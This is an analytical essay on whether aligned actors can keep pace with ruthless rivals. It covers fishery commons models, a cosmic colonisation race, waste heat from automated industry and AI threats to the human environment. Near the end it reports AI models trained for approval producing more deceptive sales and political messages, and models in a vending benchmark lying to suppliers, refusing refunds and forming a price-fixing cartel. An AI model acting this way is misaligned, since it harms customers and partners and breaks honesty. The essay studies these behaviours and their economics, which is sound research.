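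## Who gains when rivals use up a shared resource?

A rival that shares a resource with the majority can use it up without having to threaten anyone. A commons is a resource that many can use and none can keep others from using, such as fish in the open sea or oil beneath several owners' land. Patience is usually a handicap in a commons, because a rival can take now whatever a patient user leaves for later.

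### Two users and one stock

*The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) models two countries that fish the same waters. Each country values a catch by its logarithm, so doubling the catch always adds the same value, and each has its own discount factor.

The simplest case is a stock that doesn't regrow, such as oil. Suppose a patient user has a discount factor of 0.99 and an impatient one has 0.90, and each takes a fixed fraction of what remains every period.

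1. If the stock were twice as large, all of a user's catches would double, and each would be worth log 2 more. With discounting, the patient user gains log 2 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …), which is 100 log 2. The impatient user gains 10 log 2.
2. The next period counts for only 0.99 or 0.90 as much as this one. Leaving a stock R is therefore worth 99 log R to the patient user and 9 log R to the impatient one, plus a constant.
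3. The patient user chooses its catch c to maximise log c + 99 log R, and every unit it catches comes out of R. The maximum is where 1/c = 99/R, so it takes 1 unit for every 99 left behind. The impatient user takes 1 for every 9, or 11 for every 99.
4. Out of every 111 units, the patient user takes 1, the impatient user takes 11, and 99 remain.

The patient user takes 0.9% of the stock each period and the impatient user takes 9.9%. Since this ratio never changes, the impatient user gets eleven-twelfths of everything the two ever use. They use up half the stock in about six periods, which would have taken the patient user 69 periods alone. *Misreporting time preferences in the cooperative management of a common fish pool* (Gråd, 2016) gives the general formula, which yields the same figures.

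The patient user could copy its rival and take 9.9%. It would then get half the total, but half the stock would be gone in just over three periods. By its own standards this is worse than getting one-twelfth, because it cares a great deal about later periods, when there would be almost nothing to catch.

An impatient user can get a disproportionate share even when patient users far outnumber it. If 99 patient users and one impatient user all act separately, the impatient one gets 10% of the total instead of 1%, and the other 99 together take 47% of the stock every period. If the 99 act as a single user, they take only 0.9% a period. This leaves them much better off by their own standards, but the impatient user now gets eleven-twelfths of the total. Each of the 99 is also tempted to leave the group and act alone. According to Alderborn and Marín-Solano's *A Coalitional Great Fish War Model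 with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (2025), coalitions of more than two users are always unstable in the standard model when everyone moves at the same time.

### When impatience pays less

Impatience gives less of an advantage when the shared resource is fish, because fish breed. In Levhari and Mirman's model, if the users leave a stock R, it becomes R^α by the next period, measured in units where the unfished level is 1. A lower α means faster recovery, and at α = 1 nothing regrows. The derivation above still works if we replace each discount factor with α times that factor.

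| α | Patient user's catch, as a share of the stock | Impatient user's catch | Impatient user's part of the total catch | Where the stock settles, relative to its unfished level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 38% | 55% | 31% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 17% | 66% | 6% |
| 1 | 0.9% | 9.9% | 92% | It dwindles towards zero |

Competition can also destroy a resource that a patient owner would have let grow. *Fishing is not an easy game* (Da Costa, 2025) describes a version where the remaining stock multiplies by a fixed factor each period. With our two users, the stock keeps growing only if that factor is above 1.12. If the patient user had the stock alone, a factor above about 1.01 would be enough.

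The eleven-twelfths figure also depends heavily on logarithmic utility. Mitra and Sorger (2014), in *Non-cooperative resource exploitation by patient players*, studied a stock that doesn't regrow and users whose utility is a power of their catch. They proved that if two users differ only in patience, the more patient one takes less in every period, and they remark that patience "is not a virtue". But if both users' utility is the square root of their catch, the paper's equations give 21% for the patient user and 29% for the impatient one, so the impatient user gets 57% of the total. Even a patient user takes more now with square-root utility, because a future with almost nothing left is less bad for it than with logarithmic utility.

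Evidence from real fisheries is mixed on whether impatient fishers do more damage. Alderborn and Marín-Solano cite research on Brazilian shrimp fishers in which the impatient ones used more damaging gear, and research from Zanzibar in which impatient fishers exploited the stock less, perhaps because they had invested less in equipment. An impatient rival may want to take everything today but lack the equipment to do it, because it has not invested in it.

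### Fences and tanks

Patience is less of a handicap if the patient user can fence off part of the resource or store it. Sinn (1984) modelled firms whose oil seeps underground towards their neighbours unless they pump it into seepage-proof tanks. If our two users can pump equally fast and storage is free, both will race to empty the field and each will end up with half. The patient user can then use 1% of its own oil each period, and its rival cannot take the rest.

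Strategy-stealing works again in this case, because an aligned coalition that wants flexible influence can extract the resource as quickly as its rival without consuming it as quickly. The fishery model applies better to resources that nobody can keep, or that are valuable only where they are. Earth's living environment is the most important example.

But the race to fill tanks can be very wasteful. Even if pumping and storage destroyed five-sixths of the oil, the patient user's half of what was left would still be as much as it would have got from the commons. Gaudet, Moreaux and Salant (2002), in *Private Storage of Common Property*, found that private storage can eliminate the inefficiency of a commons, but can also make it worse by speeding up extraction. In one of their examples, people deforest land to establish title to it, then leave it uncultivated.

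The users could avoid the race by agreeing to divide the resource, but the impatient user would have most of the bargaining power. In the logarithmic example, it would refuse less than 91.3% of the stock because it does so well without a deal. The patient user would accept as little as 0.003%, because without a deal the commons would be nearly empty for most of the future it cares about. Any voluntary division therefore leaves the patient user with between 0.003% and 8.7% of the stock.

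Gråd notes that the same problem arises when countries negotiate fishing quotas. *A great fish war model with asymmetric players* (Breton and Keoula, 2014) showed that countries with different discount factors can all gain from cooperating, but the impatient ones may need larger shares. A patient country can therefore gain by pretending to be impatient. If both sides pretend, they may agree on quotas that leave both worse off than honesty would.

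Users might also restrain one another without formally dividing the resource. Levhari and Mirman ruled out strategies that depend on what a rival did earlier. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, allowed them and worked out when they can sustain efficient use. For instance, a user could fish lightly as long as the other does, and heavily once the other cheats. But the punishment comes later, so it deters patient users more than impatient ones.

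### A race across space

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked what would happen if many independent colonies spread through the largest imaginable commons, the unclaimed matter and energy of other stars. He assumed that nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed star systems, so whoever reaches a system first keeps it. Each colony grows for a while, then launches probes that found new colonies further out. He also assumed that the colonists' values vary enough for the race for new systems to favour some over others.

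Suppose a colony gathers 1,000 units of resources, a basic probe takes 1 unit to build, and half of these probes survive the journey. If the colony builds only basic probes, it can expect to found 500 new colonies. Another colony might use its 1,000 units to build fewer, faster probes and expect to found only two, but its descendants will reach the next systems first, so those systems will already be occupied when the 500 slower probes arrive.

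As long as the colonies in front can expect more than one surviving successor each, some of them can give up the surplus to go faster. Hanson concluded that the leading edge stabilizes only when each colony's probes leave one surviving successor on average. By then, the colonists in front use everything they have to stay there. They may also value whatever keeps them in front, because colonists who preferred to stop and build something have fallen behind.

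Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling but leaves "slow-burning trunks mostly untouched". Resources that can't support rapid growth survive because the leaders don't have time to use them. He suggested that a colonisation wave might already have passed through, which could explain why astronomers see so much unused starlight and matter. Patient colonists might be able to follow and use what remains. Hanson calculated that a second wave moving at 79% of the first one's speed would cover about half as much space.

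In an email discussion in 1998, Wei Dai suggested that the pressure would apply only at the borders between regions, leaving the interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted they would stay that way for long, but said someone would have to work out a model. Hanson (2008) later argued that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

The race also selects for speed only if it lasts many generations. *Space races*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, whereas long-range colonisation could take only a few generations. *Relativistic Colonization* describes an argument that one solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. If that is right, whoever launches the first probes could choose the values of nearly every colony, and faster mutants would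 have little time to replace those colonies.

Colonists who want something other than speed can also race first and pursue their other aims later. Their probes would have to carry instructions for those later aims, but these need not weigh much. A probe that was slower by one part in a billion would be only ten light-years behind after travelling ten billion light-years. The colonists would still burn a lot of resources along the way, but they could stop when there was nowhere left to race to. If the reachable galaxies fill a sphere evenly, about half of them lie in the outer fifth of its radius, where they are of little use as stepping stones.

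### Rivals that value the burning

Hanson's race is one way that Carlsmith's locusts, which value growth and consumption for their own sake, might arise without anyone designing them. Carlsmith thinks competition may push agents toward these values, because an agent that comes to value power for its own sake devotes fewer resources to anything else.

A treaty against burning resources for speed could greatly benefit those who want one, which would include a paperclip maximiser but not a locust. Suppose two colonisers each burn half of what they capture to keep pace with each other. If both stop, and each can check that the other is complying, neither gains ground and each has twice as much to use.

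If the other side offered a locust more territory in return for slowing down, the locust would burn the new territory too. It might agree to a border if war would destroy fuel it hoped to consume, but it would still have no reason to slow down in unclaimed space. Showing restraint as an example to a locust is also useless. Carlsmith compares it to cooperating with a program that always defects. He adds that locusts might enjoy building weapons, which would rule out an arms treaty.

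Carlsmith is unsure how bad a world of locusts would be. They would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be highly intelligent and keep learning. If any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, their world would contain a great deal of consciousness. It might also be varied, like an ecosystem, instead of repeating one pattern everywhere. He is more doubtful that pleasure or kindness to the weak would survive, and he expects wars to continue. He concludes that we shouldn't simply let unrestrained competition happen, because it is too likely to turn out very badly.

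Carlsmith chose the locust for being hard to deal with, and he finds some hope in this because real competition may never produce the one set of values that beats ours. This point is reassuring about strange goals that somebody would have to pick deliberately, but less so about locusts, since long competition would select for values like theirs.

### Can the first to arrive hold on?

The commenter who thought war in space was about 80% likely to favour defenders believed Carlsmith had overstated the danger. Things in space are far apart and hard to reach quickly, so whoever gets to a resource first could use a small part of it for defence, and an attacker would have to send far more. The commenter therefore estimated that letting locusts compete freely would lose only about 20% of the future's value.

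The two figures match if locusts take everything when attack is easier and nothing when defence is easier. But easy defence also protects locusts, and it makes arriving first more valuable. If two colonisers leave the same place at close to the speed of light and one is 1% faster, the faster one reaches a galaxy a billion light-years away about ten million years earlier and can fortify it before its rival arrives. The loss stays near 20% only if burning resources adds very little speed, or if the locusts start late or from somewhere else.

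The commenter also gave reasons why defence might fail. The most efficient structures in space may be enormous and unable to dodge, so their owner would have to choose between efficiency and safety. An attacker might also be able to set off chain reactions, for instance by making stars explode or collapsing matter into black holes. This matters most if the attacker doesn't need to capture anything intact. However, the locusts' own power stations would be just as easy to hit as the defender's structures.

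*SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, an anonymous online analysis, concludes that defence probably wins in conflicts between galaxies, but rejects several steps of the argument it examines. One of its examples is a missile travelling at 90% of the speed of light, which takes about 4,000 seconds to cover the last light-hour to its target. Pushing it sideways at 25 metres per second at the start of that stretch would shift it by 100 kilometres, enough to miss a small target. But light from the missile takes 3,600 seconds to cover the same distance, so a defender relying on telescopes at the target would have only about 400 seconds left. It would need sensors and interceptors much further out.

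Even if defence takes few resources, that does not help a side that never sets out to colonise space. Another comment under Carlsmith's talk warned that a race to launch probes would put people who want to reflect first at a disadvantage. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* argues that friendly AI may never colonise space if it obeys companies, police forces or governments, because the people in charge may oppose the idea or have no mandate for it.

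## What if the resource is the living environment that humans need?

Countries that fish the same waters all lose if the fish disappear. The living environment is an unusual commons because some of its users may not need it. An AI that could keep its machines running without people might lose very little if farmland dried up.

| Need | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Air | Oxygen, without too many pollutants | None for computing |
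| Temperature | A narrow range, for crops as well as bodies | A wider range, but chips have to shed heat |
| Water | Fresh water for drinking and farming | Some for cooling and manufacturing |
| Energy | Food, at about 100 watts per person | Electricity from any source |
| Replacement | Children, who take decades to grow up and train | Parts from mines, chip factories and assembly plants |

This difference underlies the failure that Christiano calls human fragility, in which an AI gains an advantage by wrecking the ecosystems that people rely on. He points out that an aligned coalition also has a practical reason to keep people alive, because people have to survive to work out what they want and tell their AI.

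He adds that the asymmetry may go the other way, because machines' reliance on complex infrastructure could be a greater liability than our reliance on ecosystems. But the coalition's own AI runs on machines too, so the coalition needs everything in the table. Unlike a failed harvest, which hurts only people, a chip shortage hurts both sides. The fragility of machines therefore helps humans only if they can manage without advanced AI for longer than their rival can.

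An attacker who damages the environment as a weapon wants the damage because it removes rivals. Someone who threatens such damage wants concessions and may prefer not to carry out the threat. Damage can also be a by-product of factories and power stations. In that case, a cleaner method at the same cost would satisfy everyone, but it would be no use to an attacker.

Past wars are a poor guide to environmental attacks. O'Keefe (2024) notes in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* that states expect their enemies to copy new weapons, which gives them a reason to develop defences. An AI might have no such reason if a weapon harmed only living things and the AI no longer needed human labour for upkeep. A commenter added that human victors nearly always want somewhere habitable afterwards, and suggested looking instead at how people have treated rainforests, buffalo and rats.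 These cases differ, since people clear rainforest to use the land but kill rats on purpose. O'Keefe agreed that relations between species may be the better model in the extreme case, but thought military reasoning still mattered because humans already hold the planet and an AI would have to find a way to take it from them.

### How much heat could industry add?

Industry could make Earth too hot for people even if nobody intended it and nobody burned fossil fuels. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, which the planet has to radiate into space. The summary of the interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* calls this the physical limit on Earth that would be hardest to engineer around.

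We can estimate the warming in four steps:

1. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), the world's energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules in 2025. Spread over a year, that is about 19 trillion watts, or 19 terawatts (TW).
2. Six doublings would multiply this by 64, to about 1,220 TW. About 1,200 TW of that would be new.
3. Earth absorbs about 122,000 TW of sunlight, so the new heat would add about 1%.
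4. The heat that a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. To radiate 1% more, Earth would have to become about 0.25% warmer. Seen from space, it radiates like a body at 255 kelvin (−18°C), and 0.25% of 255 is about 0.6 degrees.

Feedbacks, such as extra water vapour in the air, would add to this. The added heat from six doublings of energy use comes to about 2.3 watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere adds just under 4, which climate scientists' central estimate says would eventually warm the planet by about 3 degrees. If the climate responds to both in the same way, the heat from energy use would eventually warm it by nearly 2 degrees.

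| Doublings of energy use | Energy use | New heat, relative to absorbed sunlight | Warming before feedbacks | Time at the 2025 growth rate of 1.7% | Time if each doubling takes one to two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,220 TW | 1% | 0.6°C | 250 years | 6 to 12 years |
| 8 | 4,900 TW | 4% | 2.5°C | 330 years | 8 to 16 years |
| 10 | 19,500 TW | 16% | 10°C | 410 years | 10 to 20 years |
| 12 | 78,000 TW | 64% | 33°C | 490 years | 12 to 24 years |

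The last column uses forecasts of what would happen if machines could do all physical work. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) started from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He removed the need for human workers, added the cost of robots and chips, and calculated how fast such an economy could grow if it reinvested everything. Its output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If it reinvested only half, output would double every 20 months.

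*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) reaches a similar figure by a simpler method. Each year, American manufacturers produce output worth about half the value of their buildings and equipment, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Davidson and Hadshar think that better management by AI could reduce this to about a year, although the first doublings may take a few years. The two forecasts aren't fully independent, because Binder was one of the people who suggested this method. Both also assume that AI can do the work, so they estimate how fast growth would be after that point, but not when it will come.

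*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) calculates that if energy use grows by about 1% a year, an Earth-like planet could become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years, whatever the source of energy. A thousand years of 1% growth is about 14 doublings. An automated economy could complete those doublings in 14 to 28 years if nothing slowed it down.

The table treats all energy as new heat, which is right for nuclear power and fossil fuels. Solar panels mostly use light that would have warmed the planet anyway, but they also absorb some that would have reflected back into space, as Discover's *How Heat Death Threatens Earth, Even If We Achieve Net Zero* explains. Suppose bare ground reflects 30% of sunlight, while a panel reflects 10% and turns 20% into electricity. For every 100 units of sunlight, the panel supplies 20 units of electricity and keeps 20 more units of heat on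 Earth than the bare ground would. Solar power on this pale ground would therefore add as much heat as the table assumes, though on dark ground it might add almost none.

Davidson and Hadshar think world energy use has room to grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. A thousandfold increase could warm the planet by about 10 degrees, before counting climate feedbacks. A ten-thousandfold increase would use more energy than Earth now absorbs from the sun. There may be enough energy to run that many robots, but people couldn't live beside them unless most of the heat went elsewhere.

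Greenhouse gases would probably cause trouble before waste heat did. Binder thinks that coal and gas could power growth for a long time, and that climate damage would limit their use before scarcity did. At today's costs, an economy without coal and gas would take closer to two years than one to double. This gives an advantage to anyone who doesn't mind a hotter planet. If a reckless 1% doubled its output every year while a careful 99% doubled every two years, the reckless group would catch up in just over 13 years. The careful group could copy this strategy only by adding to the climate damage.

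### Industries that stop serving people

Ordinary business could produce this kind of growth without any AI rebelling. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) tell a fictional story in which companies adopt software that first advises managers and then replaces them. Fully automated companies make deals faster and sell more cheaply, so companies that keep human workers go out of business. Eventually, automated businesses in mining, construction, power, freight and manufacturing can get everything they need from one another, forming what Critch and Russell call a production web.

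At first, people get cheap goods and live better. But the companies pursue a mix of profit, size and market share that their software learned from human managers, and auditors can't follow the companies' decisions. People come to depend on the companies for basic needs before they realise that the companies are using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. In the best case, shutting the companies down causes decades of economic disruption and possibly famine.

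These companies could cause people's deaths without intending to. Once they can sell to one another, they no longer need healthy workers or customers, so they have no commercial reason to protect people.

A company with aligned AI could use strategy-stealing in this story. It could automate just as fully, trade with the same partners and pay its profits to human shareholders, who could spend them on protecting themselves. But each company's shareholders receive all of its profits and suffer only a small part of the damage it does to the air or climate, so even perfectly obedient companies could ruin the environment together. Governments often regulate this sort of problem, so the story also depends on regulators failing. Critch and Russell accept this, and point to American rules on food and drugs as a model for preventing it.

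*My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024) put the probability of human extinction at 85%. This included 35% for people losing control of an early AGI and 50% for people gradually handing the economy over to machines, with the last people dying by 2050. Critch expects between 1% and 10% of people to accept the handover and to gain power while it lasts. Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he thinks that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, would accept human extinction for the sake of other goals. These are his personal impressions, not based on a survey or model.

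Critch wants to protect industries that serve people rather than machines, such as healthcare, farming and education. Their owners would then have the money and a commercial reason to lobby for human survival. One commenter asked how people with no economic, political or military power could keep such protections in place. Critch replied that they couldn't, and that humans must therefore keep some power over machines. Another commenter expected AI-run industries to take so many resources that healthcare would have none left.

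A third commenter was more hopeful, because people who strongly oppose extinction hold most of the world's wealth and political power. The commenter saw the hard part as getting them to agree that the danger is real and on what to do about it. This makes Critch's 50% look high, since a large and powerful majority would have to let the process continue while its own air and water got worse. That could still happen if people came to depend on the machines before they noticed the damage.

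### Would machines reshape Earth anyway?

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen make a more sweeping argument, which they call substrate-needs convergence. The substrate is the material that an organism or machine is made of. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Machines that survive without people have to make their own replacement parts.
2. The parts and their software vary, and affect their surroundings in countless small ways.
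3. Variants whose effects help to produce more of them become more common, whether or not anybody planned it.
4. These effects gradually push conditions on Earth towards those that suit machines, most of which don't suit people.
5. No control system can detect and correct all of the effects, so people eventually die out.

Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

One critic replied that an aligned AI with no powerful rivals would see the problem coming and restrain itself, deciding what conditions to maintain instead of leaving them to natural selection. Ellen answered that no AI can track every side effect of its own hardware, and that becoming more capable only gives it more to track. As an analogy, he described a parasite that is far simpler than a rat but makes rats lose their fear of cats.

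Ellen is probably right that perfect control is impossible, but people only need the temperature, the oxygen level and a limited number of other conditions to stay within certain bounds. A thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees without tracking every molecule of air. Landry and Ellen haven't shown that small uncontrolled effects add up to a large change that even a powerful AI couldn't reverse, which their argument requires.

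The critic's reply works only if the aligned AI is dominant. If it has rivals and restraint slows its growth, it may have to choose between protecting people's surroundings and keeping up with them. But Critch's story already includes this problem, which would remain even if Landry and Ellen were wrong about natural selection among machine parts.

### How long will machines need people?

An AI that still relies on human workers would harm itself by killing them. In August 2026, Binder wrote that the factories and machines needed to automate production didn't yet exist. He expects electricity generation to take about four years to double after AGI arrives, and another two to double again. He also expects robot production to rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

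At first, AI might need people more than it does now. Davidson and Hadshar expect an early stage in which AI directs human workers and raises physical output about tenfold. When they wrote in 2025, manufacturers had built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, and the total number of robots of all kinds had most recently taken six years to double. Binder likewise thinks more people may work in factories during the boom, because machines and builders would be scarce.

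Chips are a particular weakness. The most advanced ones come from a few very expensive factories, which rely on specialised suppliers in several countries. If an AI destroyed this industry and a tenth of its remaining chips failed each year, it would lose half of its computing power in under seven years, unless it could build a replacement with the robots it had.

Dependence on human workers is a reason not to attack the environment they need, but it does little to prevent damage as a by-product. Many companies today rely on human workers and still pollute, because each company's pollution barely affects its own workforce. An AI that expects its developers to replace it within months may not care whether its chips would last seven years.

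A machine economy that still needs people may not need many. Binder points out that if humans still had to do one task in twenty, the economy could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. At its present size, it would need only about 5% of current workers. The economy's operators would have a reason to keep those people healthy, perhaps in sealed buildings, but no such reason to keep the planet fit for everyone else.

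### Moving industry, or sheltering people

The most direct way to keep waste heat off Earth is to put the machines in space. Shulman says the rest of the solar system offers about two billion times Earth's solar energy and capacity to shed heat. Data centres are a natural place to start, because they can send their results back to Earth by radio. Orbiting computers could design drugs, for example, without warming Earth.

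Their owners would still need factories on Earth until someone could make chips in space, and they would also have to want to move. If launching a data centre costs more than building one in a desert, a company that doesn't pay for the heat it produces will choose the desert. Moving industry off Earth removes a source of accidental damage, but an AI with its own chips, power and factories in space would have less to lose from ruining Earth deliberately.

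A limit on heat would still allow a lot of growth on Earth before it was reached. If governments capped new heat at 1% of absorbed sunlight, energy use could reach about 150 kilowatts for each of today's 8 billion people, compared with just over 2 now. Most people would give up little by accepting this cap, but an actor that wanted to grow as fast as possible would give up much more, since two further doublings would make it four times as large. Binder doubts that countries would hold back for long when those that allowed more heat could become vastly richer, although thousands of terawatts of industry would be very hard to hide.

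People could also protect themselves by living in sealed habitats. O'Keefe thinks that surviving in controlled environments after a severe attack would be enormously expensive, might eventually fail and would probably leave most people dead. Food alone would take 10 kilowatts of electricity per person, if lamps and crops turned 1% of it into the 100 watts of food that each person needs. For 8 billion people, that is 80 TW, about four times the world's present energy supply. A machine economy could provide that much after two or three doublings, if the people who needed it still controlled enough of the economy.

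Christiano mentions a more extreme option of putting people in cold storage and reviving them later. He thinks this could work but almost certainly won't be necessary, and that most people would be very unhappy with a world where it was.

Food reserves are simpler and would help most in a temporary emergency. A person can live for a year on the energy in about 220 kilograms of grain, so a refuge for 10,000 people would need about 2,200 tonnes a year. Feeding everyone on Earth for a year would take about 1.8 billion tonnes. Reserves can't replace a climate that no longer supports crops, but they could make it easier to shut down a production web like the one in Critch and Russell's story. A country with two years of food stored could switch off dangerous factories that also supplied its farms, and have time to rebuild the farms' supplies before people starved.

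## What does it cost to refuse ruthless methods?

A company can grow by lying to customers, bribing officials or working its staff to exhaustion. None of these methods risks extinction, and an aligned coalition would usually know how to use them, but it may refuse because it thinks they are wrong.

By refusing ruthless methods, the coalition loses the difference between what the best available method would achieve and what the best method it accepts would achieve. If an honest sales pitch works as well as a lie, the coalition loses nothing by refusing to lie. Suppose honest firms grow by 10% a year, while a fraudulent firm that starts with 1% of the market grows by 11%. The fraudulent firm would need about 500 years to reach half the market. If it could double its holdings relative to the honest firms' every year, as in the earlier example, it would need about seven years.

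### Which scruples are expensive?

Christiano expects scruples to be only a small disadvantage overall. He thinks what people want in the short term is mostly compatible with defending themselves and gaining resources, though he isn't confident about this. For instance, someone who wants good food and long holidays has less to invest, but can invest what remains as well as anyone else. He makes an exception for strong preferences about how one gains resources. An agent without such scruples could pull ahead, and strategy-stealing would then probably fail unless the majority could agree to "crush anyone unscrupulous".

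Carlsmith lists several ways good values might be a handicap. A paperclip maximiser may be willing to lie, cheat and steal when a decent agent isn't. The most competitive strategy might also involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, which decent people would regard as a loss even if the strategy won. His locusts, which burn galaxies, are an extreme case because they give up everything those galaxies could have become.

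Carlsmith adds that an actor can gain an advantage by not reflecting. It may adopt a method that causes great suffering without asking whether it should, even though it would object to the method if it thought about it. Suppose two companies could each run a million copies of an AI system, and nobody knows whether the system can suffer. One company starts immediately and the other spends two years finding out. If output doubles every year, as in the forecasts for an automated economy, the careful company will be a quarter of the size of its rival, even if it learns that the system feels nothing.

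Carlsmith cautions against taking much comfort from the success of liberal societies over the past century, because a hundred years is a small sample of possible political strategies. AI might also remove one source of that success. If free societies did well because people work and invent more when they aren't afraid, a dictatorship with millions of capable AI workers would no longer be held back by its citizens' lack of motivation.

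### Would a rival choose a method because it is repugnant?

A cruel method that rivals refuse to copy gives an AI an advantage only if it works better than the methods they use instead. Dai suggested that an AI might profit from running programs that suffer, because decent rivals won't copy it. But if the cruel method yields 8% growth a year and everyone else's humane method yields 10%, the cruel AI falls behind.

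An agent willing to use a method that disgusts its rivals gains more from their disgust when the method yields less as more people adopt it. If 100 traders share a market worth 100 a year, each earns 1. Suppose one of them leaves to sell something the others refuse to sell, in a market worth only 3 a year. She then earns 3, while the other 99 earn slightly more than 1 each. Their disgust protects her income much as a patent would, because without it they would move into the new market until it paid no better than the old one.

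This makes Dai's suggestion more plausible, because the repugnant method can be much less productive overall than the ordinary one. It also limits the damage, since the trader's share of all income rises from 1% to 2.9% and stays there unless the repugnant market grows or she can reinvest her profits at a higher rate than everyone else.

The coalition might also find a harmless version of the same method. If the programs' suffering is incidental to their work, engineers may be able to remove it while losing only a little speed. They couldn't do this if the method worked by causing suffering. A regime that tortures dissidents, for example, makes other people obey because they fear torture, so a painless version wouldn't work.

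### What does honesty earn?

An actor that keeps its word can buy on credit, share plans with partners and spend less on lawyers and guards. Suppose a buyer gains 10 a year from dealing with a supplier. Cheating would bring a one-time gain of 30, but the supplier would leave if it found out. With an annual discount factor of 0.9, the lost future deals are worth 90, so a buyer who is sure to be caught does better by staying honest. If the supplier discovers only a quarter of such frauds, the expected loss falls to 22.5 and cheating becomes profitable.

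Honesty is most valuable among partners who deal with one another repeatedly and can discover lies. It gives less protection against an actor that needs its partners only until it has enough power to ignore them, because such an actor could be honest for years and then betray them all.

The law can deter some of the lies that partners miss. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) points out that the harm from deceptive AI marketing usually falls on the public, and that companies may answer for it only when a court finds them liable. Suppose a fraud earns 100, and the authorities catch one fraud in ten and confiscate the proceeds. They would have to add a fine of more than 900 for fraud to lose money on average. Even that fine would do little to deter a company that could go bankrupt instead of paying, or an AI that expected no court to be able to reach it.

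### Training models to win customers and votes

Most experiments on AI models are designed to test whether a model behaves ruthlessly, not whether that behaviour wins against a restrained rival.

El and Zou trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each subject, a model wrote two versions, and twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, commented on both and chose one. One method trained the model to imitate the version that most of them preferred, and a second also trained it to predict their comments. El and Zou told the models to stay truthful.

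The researchers then compared each trained model with its untrained version on new subjects, and used GPT-4o to flag harmful messages. Training increased the rate of harmful messages in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80.

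*Moloch's Bargain* reports in its summary that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. The table gives both measures for the second method. The gain in win rate is how many percentage points above 50% the trained model scored against the untrained one.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training | Most that deception could have added to the win rate |
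|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% | 1.3 points |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.6 points |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% | 3.2 points |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% | 3.6 points |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% | 2.8 points |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% | 2.4 points |

The last column gives a rough upper limit on how much deceptive messages contributed to each gain. It assumes that every deceptive message won all of its comparisons and that an honest one would have won half. For the two largest gains, Llama's in sales and Qwen's on social media, more than two-thirds of the improvement must have come from messages in which GPT-4o found no deception. A company that replaced the deceptive messages with honest ones would have kept most of its advantage. This fits Christiano's guess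 that having scruples is usually only a small disadvantage.

The other results are less clear. In three of the four remaining cases, the ceiling is high enough to cover the whole gain. One of these is Llama's social media posts, which became more popular while becoming less deceptive, so something other than deception must have helped. GPT-4o also flagged about a quarter of Llama's campaign statements as populist after training, up from 23%. That is too many to tell from the same calculation whether inflammatory rhetoric was winning the votes.

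El and Zou also asked real people to compare Llama's product descriptions. Participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. The training evidently made the descriptions more persuasive to people as well as to simulated customers. But few of the descriptions were deceptive, so this isn't evidence that lying made them more persuasive.

The simulated customers never received a product, and the voters never learned that a claim was false. Deception therefore seems to carry a smaller penalty here than it would in a market with reviews and refunds. Both models are also tiny by current standards. A more direct experiment would train a second copy of each model on the same feedback, with all deceptive messages removed, and have the two copies compete.

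### A year of selling drinks

*Vending-Bench 2*, from the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs, tests larger models on a longer task. Each model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, and the goal is to finish with as much money as possible. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. In the Arena, a competitive version, several models run machines at the same location. The models can email, trade with and pay one another, and they are told that their rivals are AI systems but not which ones.

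Andon Labs has told models in its tests to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance. Ruthless behaviour in these tests may therefore partly reflect obedience, although a model that firmly rejects ruthless methods would presumably still avoid them under that instruction.

Results from early 2026 seemed to favour ruthlessness. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6, from Anthropic, earned the most in the single-player version and formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena. But in April, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 with clean tactics, while Opus lied to suppliers and refused refunds. That account comes from Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), which relayed a post by Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5. Altman had an obvious interest in the result, but Andon Labs itself later cited earlier GPT models as examples of good scores without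 misconduct.

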